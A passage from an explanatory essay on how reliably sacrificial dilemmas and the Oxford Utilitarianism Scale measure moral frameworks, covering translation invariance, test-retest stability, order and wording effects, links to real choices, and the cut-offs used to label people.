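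The explicit statement is an awkward standard for judging the scale. Kahane and colleagues distrust people's own reports of whether they accept utilitarianism, and they note that the statement does not fully separate the two dimensions. It also predicted responses to their "greater good" dilemmas less well than the impartial beneficence subscale did (.27 against .50). These dilemmas include a choice between one's own interests and those of distant strangers. A modest correlation with the statement might therefore reflect a weakness in the scale, the statement or both.

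The dilemmas are the better evidence for the impartial beneficence subscale because they concern particular cases. The subscale's correlation with them was .50 in the original sample and .54 in Germany. But some correlation is to be expected, because both are about whether people should make sacrifices for strangers.

### The scale in other languages

A quiz maker or an AI developer might want to use the same nine statements around the world. Comparisons between groups are fair only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Suppose English and Hungarian speakers have the same attitude to self-sacrifice, but the Hungarian word for "obliged" sounds stricter. The Hungarian speakers would then agree less with the kidney statement and wrongly appear less impartial.

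In *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (2024), Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues checked for such problems with data from about 18,000 people. A network of psychology laboratories had collected the data for an international study of moral reasoning. Oshiro and colleagues excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks, such as rejecting the claim that they had been to the moon three times.

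They first tested how well the two-dimensional model fitted in each language. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), has a maximum of 1, and researchers commonly treat .90 as acceptable and .95 as good. The English version scored .92, lower than the .97 and .98 that Kahane and colleagues reported. Greek had the best fit, at .98, and Hungarian the worst, at .77.

They then compared each of the 14 translations with the English version in increasingly strict tests:

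| What the test requires | Translations that passed |
|---|---|
| The statements form the same two groups, with the same general structure | 6 of 14: French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish, Turkish |
| Each statement is also tied equally strongly to its dimension | 5 of 14: all of these except Russian |
| People with the same underlying attitude also give the same ratings | None |

Researchers normally compare average scores only after a translation passes the last test. No translation passed it, so a difference between, say, the French and American averages could come from the questionnaire rather than from people's ethics.

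The size of the problem varies greatly between versions. In the Chinese version, differences in how the statements work account for a gap of about 5 points in the sum of the five impartial beneficence ratings, or about one point per statement on the 1–7 scale. That is nearly as large as the typical spread between individuals. In the French version, the corresponding gap is less than a tenth of a point. A different method, which tolerates small departures from invariance, also indicated that the French, Slovak and Spanish versions are comparable.

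A translation that fails the tests may still be useful in its own country. The Greek version fitted well by itself but failed the first comparison with English, apparently because of minor differences. Oshiro and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from translation, real cultural differences or faults in the original model. Their volunteers were also not representative of their countries.

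Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, report more favourable results. They tested a Spanish version on 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia, found the same two dimensions in each country and reported measurement invariance. This is compatible with the 15-language study, in which Oshiro and colleagues compared translations with the English original. People in different countries may understand the same Spanish text in much the same way, even if it does not work exactly like the English one.

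The German results suggest that better translation may solve only part of the problem. The German version in the 15-language study failed the first test. Ambrasė and colleagues made a new translation, and the two-dimensional model fitted it much better than a one-dimensional model (a CFI of .92 against .38). But the fit was good only after they allowed for extra similarity between the leg and kidney statements, and between the statements on caring equally about everyone and on giving away money. Impartial beneficence may therefore contain narrower attitudes, such as a willingness to give up part of one's body. Other researchers have proposed dividing the subscale for this reason. Ambrasė and colleagues object that utilitarians treat these attitudes as parts of one commitment, but people who answer the scale may still hold some of them without the others, just as they may score high on one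 of the scale's two dimensions and low on the other.

Even the separation between the two subscales may not hold everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used a Chinese version with a six-point scale and reported reliabilities of .79 for impartial beneficence, .86 for instrumental harm and .89 for all nine statements. If the subscales were unrelated, the reliability of the full scale would be only about .72. The reported .89 implies a correlation of roughly .7 between them, close to the result for Western philosophers. The same calculation gives about .04 for the German sample and .06 for the French one, almost exactly the correlations the researchers observed. The Chinese version's participants may have connected the two attitudes. But agreement always counts as utilitarian on this scale, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would also score high on both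 subscales.

### What one person's scores can support

Most of the reliabilities that Oshiro and colleagues found were between .5 and .7, and none reached .8. With a reliability of .6 and the spread of scores in the original samples, one person's subscale score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 95% range is about 1.5 points either side, so someone who scores 4 on instrumental harm might have a true score anywhere from 2.5 to 5.5. Emma's scores of 6 and 1.5 are far enough apart to show a real difference between her two attitudes, but scores of 4.5 and 3.5 would not be.

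These values are low partly because the questionnaire is short. By the standard formula, a four-statement subscale with a reliability of .6 would need about 11 similar statements to reach .8. Kahane and colleagues designed the scale to study how utilitarian tendencies in the general public relate to other traits across hundreds of people, and the noise matters less in that kind of research. They did not intend it for classifying philosophers, and they point out that one can simply ask philosophers about their views.

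They also did not design it to identify any moral framework other than utilitarianism. All nine statements are about views that utilitarians hold, and people can disagree with them for many reasons. A Kantian might reject the statements on harm because they allow people to be used as means. A virtue ethicist might think that a good parent should favour her own child, and an egoist might see no reason to give up a kidney. All three could have low totals, and their scores would not show which of them, if any, was a deontologist.

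Some utilitarians would not get the highest scores either. Kahane and colleagues placed classical act utilitarianism at the top of the scale, so a rule utilitarian, who judges acts by the rules that would produce the most welfare if widely followed, should score lower. She might reject torture because she thinks a general rule against it does more good. Her low score for instrumental harm would match her answer, but a reader who took it as a sign of deontology would be wrong about her reasons.

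## How much answers change with time, order and wording

Researchers usually estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking how well one part of a test agrees with another. This doesn't show whether the same person would get the same score next week. Labeling someone's moral framework implies that they would, because readers take a label like "utilitarian" to describe a lasting trait.

### The same dilemmas a week later

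Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, surveyed 122 adults twice. According to *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), participants answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, then answered them again at least eight days later. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at .66.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then ran their own study, which tracked each answer separately. They analysed answers from 288 people, nearly all British, who rated six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names in the second session to make the stories harder to recognize.

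| Proposed act | Correlation between sessions | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five people | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient so that his organs can save five others | .61 | 30% | 8% |
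| Kill one hostage so that the others can escape | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | .66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. People switched between "should" and "should not" in 14% of cases and moved onto or off the midpoint in about another 11%, so roughly a quarter of the verdicts changed. The switches between "should" and "should not" averaged 3.6 points, so they were not mainly small moves from 3 to 5.

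The organ case had the fewest changes but a below-average correlation. Most people firmly reject that killing, so ratings vary little from person to person, and a few large changes can weaken the correlation. The percentages are therefore useful alongside the correlations.

The two correlations of .66 measure different things, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say theirs replicates the earlier one. Helzer and colleagues correlated people's averages over five dilemmas, while the later figure is the typical correlation for a single dilemma. Averages should be more stable than single ratings. For example, if ratings of any two different dilemmas in the later study correlated .30, people's averages over all six would correlate about .86 between sessions. The averages in the earlier study may have correlated only .66 because yes-or-no answers carry less information than seven-point ratings.

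The changes were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a small, erratic group. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% did so once, 16% twice and 5% more often. These figures are close to the roughly 40%, 39%, 16% and 4% we would expect if every answer had the same 14% chance of crossing.

Answers to sacrificial dilemmas also seem to be about as stable over time as answers to other moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with responses to the statements in two general questionnaires about moral values and found similar stability on three measures.

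### Whether people had changed their minds

A changed answer is not a fault in the test if the person reconsidered and reached a better view. To see whether this explained the changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session and analysed data from 241 of them.

Compared with other participants, those whose answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, or moved onto or off it, between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of doing so again before the third. The researchers had expected a reasoned change of mind to last, so this pattern fits people who were undecided throughout better than people who had settled on a new view.

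Reflective people did not change their ratings noticeably more often than others. When only moves across, onto or off the midpoint counted as changes, people who enjoy effortful thinking changed slightly more often and people who did well on reasoning puzzles changed slightly less often. The measure of how much people enjoy thinking was unreliable in this sample.

When asked directly, about 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one story after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the changed verdicts. Self-reports are weak evidence on their own, but all three tests suggest that reasons explain only a small part of the instability.

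Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention carelessness, tiredness and mood as other possible causes of changed answers, but did not test them. About one participant in seven would give opposite answers to the same dilemma in two successive weeks. The researchers consider this too much error for studies that use one dilemma to measure a lasting utilitarian tendency.

People's answers vary even within a single sitting. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) gave psychology students a moral values questionnaire six times in 20 to 25 minutes. The students answered by moving a slider, so they could not simply repeat a remembered number. Each student's answers varied, though less than answers varied between students. Changes in concern about harm and fairness seemed partly separate from changes in concern about loyalty, authority and purity. Surdina and Sanborn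 take this to mean that the values themselves fluctuate slightly, since imprecise slider movements would affect all the answers alike.

### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. They were concerned that developers of AI tools that learn people's moral preferences from surveys usually survey each person only once. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions or the order of the facts shuffled. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

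In one of the hard cases, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and was of normal weight. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient.

Boerstler and colleagues counted how often each person's answer to a repeated case differed from the one that person gave most often. The rate was 1% or less in the easy cases and 12% to 14% in the second study's three hard cases. In the first study, only one repeated case really divided the participants, and its rate was 10%. The article's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%.

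These rates understate how often two answers disagree. A person who chooses the first patient 86% of the time will give different answers on 24% of random pairs of occasions (2 × .86 × .14). Some participants always gave the same answer and others were close to 50–50, so the average rate of disagreement for the hard cases is 17% to 20%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six repeated cases.

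Slips of the finger were not the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They weren't rushing either, since in the hard cases they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case.

Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to years of life, waiting time and the other facts, then calculated how far apart the two patients were by her own standards. In the hard cases, people were more consistent when the gap was larger (r = .43). Someone can therefore change her answer from one day to the next without changing her values, because she is nearly indifferent between the two options.

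The researchers trained a separate model to predict each participant's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person in different sessions made the same prediction for an average of 80% of pairs. The figure was 73% for models of different people and 89% for models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules. The gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people also decided somewhat differently from one session to the next, though the simulated person's strict rules may have been easier for the models to learn.

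### The order of the dilemmas

Answers can also change within minutes, depending on which dilemmas came before. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, wrote five versions of a story in which a runaway train will kill three workers unless someone causes the death of one stranger. They first gave 100 students one version each. Average agreement with the proposed act, on a scale from 1 to 6, ranged from 1.95 for pushing a person off a bridge to 4.45 for throwing a switch. Every version had the same numbers of people killed and saved, so the differences in agreement came from the details of the act.

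Another 50 people then judged all five versions. Half began with the switch and ended with the push, and the other half judged them in reverse order.

| | Switch first, push last | Push first, switch last |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with throwing the switch | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Average agreement with pushing | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Share who disagreed with throwing the switch | 32% | 68% |
| Average number of the five acts accepted | 2.7 | 1.3 |

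The last row follows from the percentages Wiegmann and colleagues published for each version. On a quiz that counted pro-sacrifice answers, people would score about half as "utilitarian" in one order as in the other.

The effect worked in only one direction. People who had rejected the push became more reluctant to throw the switch, but people who had approved of the switch were no more willing to push. Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry in earlier research. In one study, the share of people who accepted throwing the switch fell from 94% to 78% when the footbridge case came first, while the share who accepted pushing stayed just under half. Wiegmann and colleagues think their own effect was larger because each of their five versions differed only slightly from the next.

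One possible explanation is that people who reject the push look for a justification, such as a rule against killing innocent people, and then apply it to the remaining cases. People who approve of the switch may not need a justification, so they would have no principle to carry over. Another possible explanation is that the push provokes an emotion strong enough to affect later judgments. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

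Training in philosophy may not protect against these effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that several morally irrelevant factors that influence lay people also influence professional philosophers.

Small, gradual changes in a dilemma sway only some people. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, gave 179 people a bridge dilemma many times while raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most were consistent, but 24.6% either changed their answer at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their answer at a given number depended on whether the number was rising or falling. For example, someone might begin to accept the sacrifice at 20 lives as the number rises, but still accept it at 10 as the number falls. Only hysteresis is a kind of instability, because a person who changes her answer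 at the same threshold in both directions is responding to the stakes, as a threshold deontologist would.

People can remove some of their own inconsistencies when they reconsider their answers. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first, they rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs, although the average difference was only about one point. Everyone then judged the cases again. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% among people who again saw the cases one at a time, and by 38% among those who saw each pair on one screen. It fell by 48% among people who also saw their earlier answers and were asked whether those answers were consistent, but this was not a statistically significant improvement on the 38% reduction.

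A quiz could use this method by showing similar cases together and inviting people to revise their answers. Many inconsistencies would still remain. The experiment also took place in a single session, so we do not know whether the revised judgments would last longer than the original ones.

### The wording of the question

Studies also differ in what they ask people to judge. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked what a named character should do, while others ask what "you" would do. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale cite evidence that "is it acceptable?" and "would you do it?" may involve different psychological processes. In the CNI studies, asking "would you do it?" raised the general preference for inaction (I) and tended to lower sensitivity to norms (N). Dual-process theory can explain the rise in I as a stronger aversion to causing harm, but it cannot easily explain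 the drop in N.

The two shifts can cancel out in a simple count of pro-sacrifice answers. We put the estimates from the 2017 CNI studies into the model's equations to calculate how often people would accept standard sacrifices. For the first study of wording, the rate is about 45% whether people are asked what is acceptable or what they would do. For the second, it is 52% when they are asked what is acceptable and 47% when they are asked what they would do.

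The wording matters more when a norm requires someone to act but doing nothing has the better outcome. In these cases, the predicted rates of acting for the two wordings are 57% and 44% in the first study, and 54% and 43% in the second. Two quizzes that ask these different questions could therefore produce similar numbers of pro-sacrifice answers even though their participants were responding to norms differently.

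Gawronski and colleagues also warn that implausible stories can change people's answers and produce misleading results. People may find runaway trolleys more amusing than troubling, so the same person could score differently on a more realistic set of dilemmas.

### How many questions a dependable score needs

Longer tests reduce the effect of chance, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has a reliability of r and we make it k times as long by adding questions of the same kind, its new reliability is:

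new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Adding similar dilemmas raises reliability because chance errors partly cancel out, while whatever the questions have in common adds up. If three footbridge-like dilemmas have a reliability of .74, reaching .90, a usual standard for decisions about individuals, would take 3.16 times as many, or about ten. The 95% range around one person's score would then shrink from about 1.0 standard deviation on either side to about 0.6.

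The other instruments would need many more questions to reach .90:

| Score | Current number of questions | Current reliability | Questions needed for .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three footbridge-like dilemmas | 3 | .74 | 10 |
| Instrumental harm on the Oxford scale | 4 | about .60 | 24 |
| N in the CNI model | 48 | .67 | about 215 |
| C in the CNI model | 48 | .65 | about 235 |
| U in process dissociation | 18 | .30 | about 380 |
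| I in the CNI model | 48 | .35 | about 800 |

Nobody is likely to answer even 215 dilemmas, let alone 800. A score that has to last may require still more, because the reliabilities in the table come from single sittings and leave out changes from week to week.

The footbridge test needs few questions because its questions are nearly the same. A person who refuses to push one stranger to his death will usually refuse to push another. Ten such dilemmas would precisely measure how willing she is to kill someone with her own hands in an emergency, but not her views on lying, charity or what she owes her family. The batteries for process dissociation and the CNI model cover more varied topics, and a person's answers to different topics agree less. A quiz maker therefore has to choose between a short, narrow test and a broad one that is either noisy or very long.

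Ten dilemmas may also be too few for the footbridge test. The formula assumes that errors in different answers are independent, but people carry verdicts from one case to similar ones. Of the 20 people who began Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment by rejecting the push, 17 disagreed with throwing the switch at the end. A later answer may partly repeat an earlier one, which can make near-identical questions look more reliable than they are.

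In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or checked tests of life-and-death moral decisions. They judged only two of the tests sound: the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and the Defining Issues Test, which is based on a theory that people's moral reasoning matures in stages. They considered neither a gold standard, because each covers only a limited part of moral decision-making.

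Defenders of dilemma tests can reply that averages are fairly stable even when single answers are not. Helzer and colleagues asked two further groups, of 130 and 327 people, to make 32 moral judgments each across eight contexts known to affect the answers. People kept their relative standing from one context to another, and their combined answers were almost perfectly consistent. This is unsurprising, because the average of 32 judgments would have a reliability of .91 even if any two of them correlated only .25. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also think that most influences that disturb single answers probably average out over several dilemmas.

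This is a good defence of long tests in research, where psychologists mainly need to know who scores higher than whom. A five-question quiz gains much less from averaging. Its results also depend on the answers staying the same, because it compares each person's score with a fixed cut-off. If a change of order made everyone accept one fewer sacrifice, their ranking would stay the same, but everyone who had accepted exactly three of the five, the minimum for the label "utilitarian", would lose it.

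## Whether dilemma answers predict other judgments and behaviour

Even if a person gets the same score on sacrificial dilemmas every time, the score might describe only how she judges those dilemmas. But if her answers come from utilitarianism, she should also judge lies, punishment and the treatment of animals by their effects on welfare, and her behaviour should partly reflect those judgments.

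### Lies, punishment and animals

Kahane and colleagues found in 2012 that endorsing sacrifice in dilemmas was not associated with approving of beneficial lies, although a utilitarian accepts either when it does more good than harm. Approval of breaking promises may also be unrelated to answers about sacrifice, since truth-telling and promise-keeping formed a separate factor from instrumental harm when Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford scale.

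One possible reason is that most people find pushing a man off a footbridge shocking but refusing to tell a helpful lie too strict. Someone who often overrides her first reaction could therefore accept the push and reject the lie, which fits neither utilitarianism nor deontology. Everett and Kahane argue that any counterintuitive judgment may take effort, whether it is utilitarian, Kantian or selfish. The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence if nearly everyone approves of helpful lies, because their answers would then differ too little to distinguish them.

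Lies matter here partly because they are common. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) describe every white lie as a trolley-style decision between active harm and a greater good. If they are right, pro-sacrifice answers fail to carry over even to the most familiar kind of trolley-style decision.

Utilitarians deny that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for its own sake. Most people disagree, and their views about what wrongdoers deserve also affect their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In four studies with 1,116 participants, Conway et al. varied whether the person to be sacrificed was guilty or innocent. When the victim was guilty, participants had lower D scores, meaning less aversion to the harm, but their U scores did not change. A strict utilitarian would give a guilty person's welfare the same weight as anyone else's. The studies also measured belief in a just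 world, in which people get what they deserve. People who held this belief more strongly had lower U scores and somewhat lower D scores, but both links disappeared once the researchers accounted for psychopathy.

Everett and Kahane cite an experiment in which people prioritised humans over animals more when prompted to think deliberately than when prompted to think emotionally. Deliberation seems to have moved them away from utilitarian impartiality, whereas dual-process theory holds that it moves people towards the utilitarian answer in the footbridge case.

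Family loyalty has no clear link to dilemma answers either. In the 2014 studies, answers to sacrificial dilemmas barely correlated with answers to cases such as whether to save one's mother or a peace negotiator. Health rationing looks closer to the trolley cases. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) found that setting a dilemma in the pandemic did not produce more pro-sacrifice answers. But the study compared two versions of a story, so it doesn't show whether someone who would divert the trolley also wants hospitals to ration care by the number of lives saved.

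### A real choice about mice

Few experiments have compared what people say about a sacrifice with what they do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first asked 208 students to rate the sacrifice in ten hypothetical dilemmas from "absolutely inappropriate" to "absolutely appropriate". One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

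| | Real choice | Imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Did not press the button | 16% | 34% |
| Odds ratio linking the ten dilemmas to pressing | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| 95% range, calculated from the published results | 0.66 to 2.74 | 1.08 to 4.25 |

Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do to imaginary mice, but did not predict to a statistically significant degree what they did when the mice were in front of them. The estimated odds ratio for that choice was 1.35, where 1 would mean that the dilemmas carried no information about it. Taken at face value, this estimate would raise an 84% chance of pressing only to about 88%.

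Answers to the ten dilemmas did predict how students experienced the real choice. Among those who pressed, students who had approved more strongly of hypothetical sacrifices pressed sooner. Students with stronger approval also felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision. Psychopathy, empathic concern and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not predict whether students pressed, although all three were related to their hypothetical answers.

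Bostyn and colleagues conclude that the dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) object that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The table shows why, since a true odds ratio of 2 would fit the ranges for both groups. Bostyn and Roets accept that the study was too small for this comparison, but maintain that the real-choice group alone had at least a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one in the imagined group. That figure looks too high, because the published odds ratio and test statistic imply a standard error of about 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, which would give only about a 56% chance. The study therefore makes a very strong link unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

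Some students may also have doubted the set-up. Only 12 were certain that no shock would follow, but the average student put the chance of no shock at 55%. The results did not change when the researchers excluded those 12 or when they adjusted for each student's level of doubt. Most students also reported strong discomfort, which suggests that they took the choice seriously.

Real and hypothetical choices differ more clearly in their rates than in how well they can be predicted. Students facing real mice were less than half as likely to leave the button alone as those given the hypothetical version, and earlier virtual-reality experiments also found that more people chose to sacrifice when the dilemma was more lifelike. Bostyn and colleagues attribute the real choices to genuine concern for the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen reply that this assumes what needs to be shown, because the researchers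 labelled pressing "consequentialist" before they had any evidence of the students' reasons. A real countdown might simply make people readier to act.

People are not good at predicting how choices shift when a dilemma becomes real. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues described a choice between keeping money and sparing another person pain. About 74% of the people they surveyed expected the rule against harming others to have more influence when the choice was real. But participants in the experiment were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

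### Shocks to people and other people's money

Mice may not be a fair substitute for people, so later research used human volunteers and real but safe shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, reports two studies with 794 participants, who first answered hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, each participant met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder.

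This time, the hypothetical answers predicted the choices. The article calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest". The results of the two experiments are compatible because the mouse result was so imprecise.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn says that the first decision did not help predict the second. Two-thirds of people can choose the same way twice even when the two choices are unrelated, if one option is much more popular. For example, if 79% choose that option each time and the choices are unrelated, 33% will switch.

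Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly. Others gave reasons that are hard to assign to a framework. One participant spared the person sitting alone because the other two at least had each other. A utilitarian could reason this way if she thought shared pain is easier to bear, but conventional scoring would count her refusal to press as deontological. Another participant wanted to leave the outcome to fate and avoid responsibility for choosing a victim, which is not obviously the same as believing it is wrong to harm someone.

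Other researchers have used money or goods. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014) cites evidence that people still judge the switch and footbridge cases differently when the harm is a lost job or damaged property instead of a death. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they studied real trolley choices before the mouse experiment. In one of their designs, participants' decisions changed how many donated meals went to different children. Bostyn and Roets think this differs from inflicting pain, because the children gained meals whatever the participant chose.

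In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) ran a test over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. He showed them 15 scenarios in which a trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, and they could pull a lever to divert it onto a second track. One scenario, chosen at random, was carried out. Dickinson classified people as utilitarian if they minimized the number of lost bonuses in all 12 scenarios where the two tracks held different numbers.

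People whose earlier answers met the same standard were 13 percentage points more likely to meet it now, a notable difference after so long, even after adjustment for age, sex, performance on reasoning puzzles and other traits. But in some of the 12 scenarios one track is empty, so anyone paying attention can save every bonus. When Dickinson looked only at scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test. About 87% of participants minimized the losses in all six of those scenarios, so the label "utilitarian" would fit nearly everyone and be of little use for telling people apart.

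All three experiments therefore suggest a weak positive link, although the estimate from the mouse experiment is too uncertain to be much evidence on its own. The experiments also cover only choices that closely resemble the dilemmas. Donating money resembles them less, and in the 2014 studies the amount people gave from a real bonus was not significantly related to their pro-sacrifice answers.

### People who live by demanding views

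Researchers can also check a measure by giving it to people whose behaviour already shows the trait it is meant to measure. For impartial beneficence, the obvious candidates are effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the best ways to help others, and people who give a kidney to a stranger. Kahane and colleagues mention large donations and kidney donation as sacrifices that an impartial standpoint could require.

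Many effective altruists pledge to give at least 10% of their income to cost-effective charities. Kahane and colleagues calculate that someone on the median British salary of about £27,000 would then give £2,700 a year, about 16 times the median British donation of £168. They add that even this arguably falls well short of what strict utilitarianism demands.

High impartial beneficence scores among such people would be good evidence for the subscale, but would not show that they are utilitarians. A kidney donor might act from compassion or religious duty and still think it wrong to harm one innocent person to save five. Instrumental harm scores would therefore be better evidence of whether donors are utilitarians. A donor who scored high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm would show that someone can live by the utilitarian concern for strangers without accepting that it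 is right to harm some people to save more.

Results from effective altruists are harder to interpret than those from kidney donors, because the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer helped to inspire effective altruism. Many effective altruists probably know utilitarian theory, so their high scores on both subscales might reflect what they have read as much as the attitudes that led them to give.

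People also make great sacrifices for reasons other than impartial concern. Kahane and colleagues note that some people give their lives for their family, country or religious group, and that someone might risk death to save a drowning child yet see no reason to give up an affluent lifestyle. A tester would need to know whom people help and why, as well as how much they give up.

### Single acts and averages

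Defenders of dilemma measures can fairly respond to weak results like these by pointing out that broad attitudes usually predict single acts poorly. Each act also depends on mood, the effort or expense involved, other people and chance. A religious person may miss a service because she is ill. Her attendance over a year is a better measure of her faith, since such accidents partly cancel out.

The arithmetic can make a large difference. Suppose a test correlates r with each of k acts, and any two of the acts correlate a with each other. The test's correlation with the average of all k acts is then:

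correlation with the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

Suppose a test of moral outlook has a correlation of .15 with any single act, and the acts have a correlation of .10 with one another. The test then explains about 2% of the variation in a single act, but its correlation with the average of 20 such acts is .39, which explains about 15%. A single laboratory act, such as pressing a button, therefore could not refute a measure of someone's general moral outlook, and a test that is only modestly related to one act might still be useful for predicting a pattern of conduct.

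But the formula implies that if r is zero, the correlation with the average is zero however many acts we add. The defence is also much less help with moral judgments than with behaviour, because researchers have already compared averages of judgments. In the third of the 2014 studies, people's answers to a whole set of questions about helping strangers and future generations were unrelated to their answers across several sacrificial dilemmas.

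Averaging also works only if departures from a person's usual behaviour are mostly noise. In the experiment with human volunteers, many people changed their choice because somebody had already suffered. Averaging their two choices would make them look undecided between utilitarianism and deontology, when they were following a consistent idea of fairness.

In a different defence, which Bostyn and Roets discuss, Joshua Greene and Dillon Plunkett say that trolley dilemmas are meant mainly to reveal processes within people, such as why the same person accepts the switch and rejects the push, rather than differences between people. This defence protects much of the research from the mouse result, but it doesn't support a quiz meant to tell people apart.

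### What would show a framework at work

Strong evidence for a general framework would have to cover several moral topics. Researchers could ask the same people about sacrifices, lies, promises, punishment, animals and family, using several questions on each topic. If people were answering on utilitarian grounds, those who gave the utilitarian answer on one topic should tend to give it on the others, even after the researchers allowed for callousness and careless answering.

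The questions should include some where the utilitarian answer is popular, such as telling a kind lie, and some where it is unpopular, such as killing a patient for his organs. Otherwise, someone who just likes unpopular conclusions could be mistaken for a utilitarian. Changing facts that a utilitarian considers irrelevant would also help. If someone accepts a sacrifice only when the victim is guilty or foreign, total welfare does not decide her answer.

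To test whether a framework label predicts behaviour, researchers would need records of many choices that require sacrifice, collected over months or years, including donations, diet and honesty when a lie would help. The label should predict these choices better than separate scores for instrumental harm and impartial beneficence do. If it does not, classifying someone as "a utilitarian" does not help predict her conduct once we have the two scores.

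## From scores to types of person

To sort people into types, a quiz maker has to choose cutoffs on a range of scores. Kahane and colleagues did this with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They split the 282 people in their later sample at 4, the midpoint of the 1–7 scale, on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, and named the four resulting groups.

| Group | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | People |
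|---|---|---|---|
| "Utilitarians" | high | high | 50 |
| "Impartials" | high | low | 67 |
| "Instrumentalists" | low | high | 47 |
| "Deontologists" | low | low | 118 |

The researchers introduced the names only to make some results easier to follow, and warned readers not to treat them as "firm categorizations". A quiz that gave people these names as results would contradict that warning. It would label 118 people deontologists because they did not endorse statements that utilitarians accept, although egoists and virtue ethicists can reject the same statements.

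### Where the cut falls

Even with a cut-off of 4, which seems natural because it means "neither agree nor disagree", a tester has to decide how to class people who score exactly 4. The four groups include everyone, so the researchers must have classed these people as high or low. They report that 35% of the sample scored above 4 on impartial beneficence and 24% on instrumental harm, yet they classed 41% and 34% as high. They therefore seem to have counted a score of exactly 4 as high. About 18 people were classed as high on impartial beneficence because of that decision, as were about 29 on instrumental harm.

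Other changes to the rule matter more:

| Rule for calling someone a utilitarian | Share of the 282 people |
|---|---|
| Total score above 4 | 26% |
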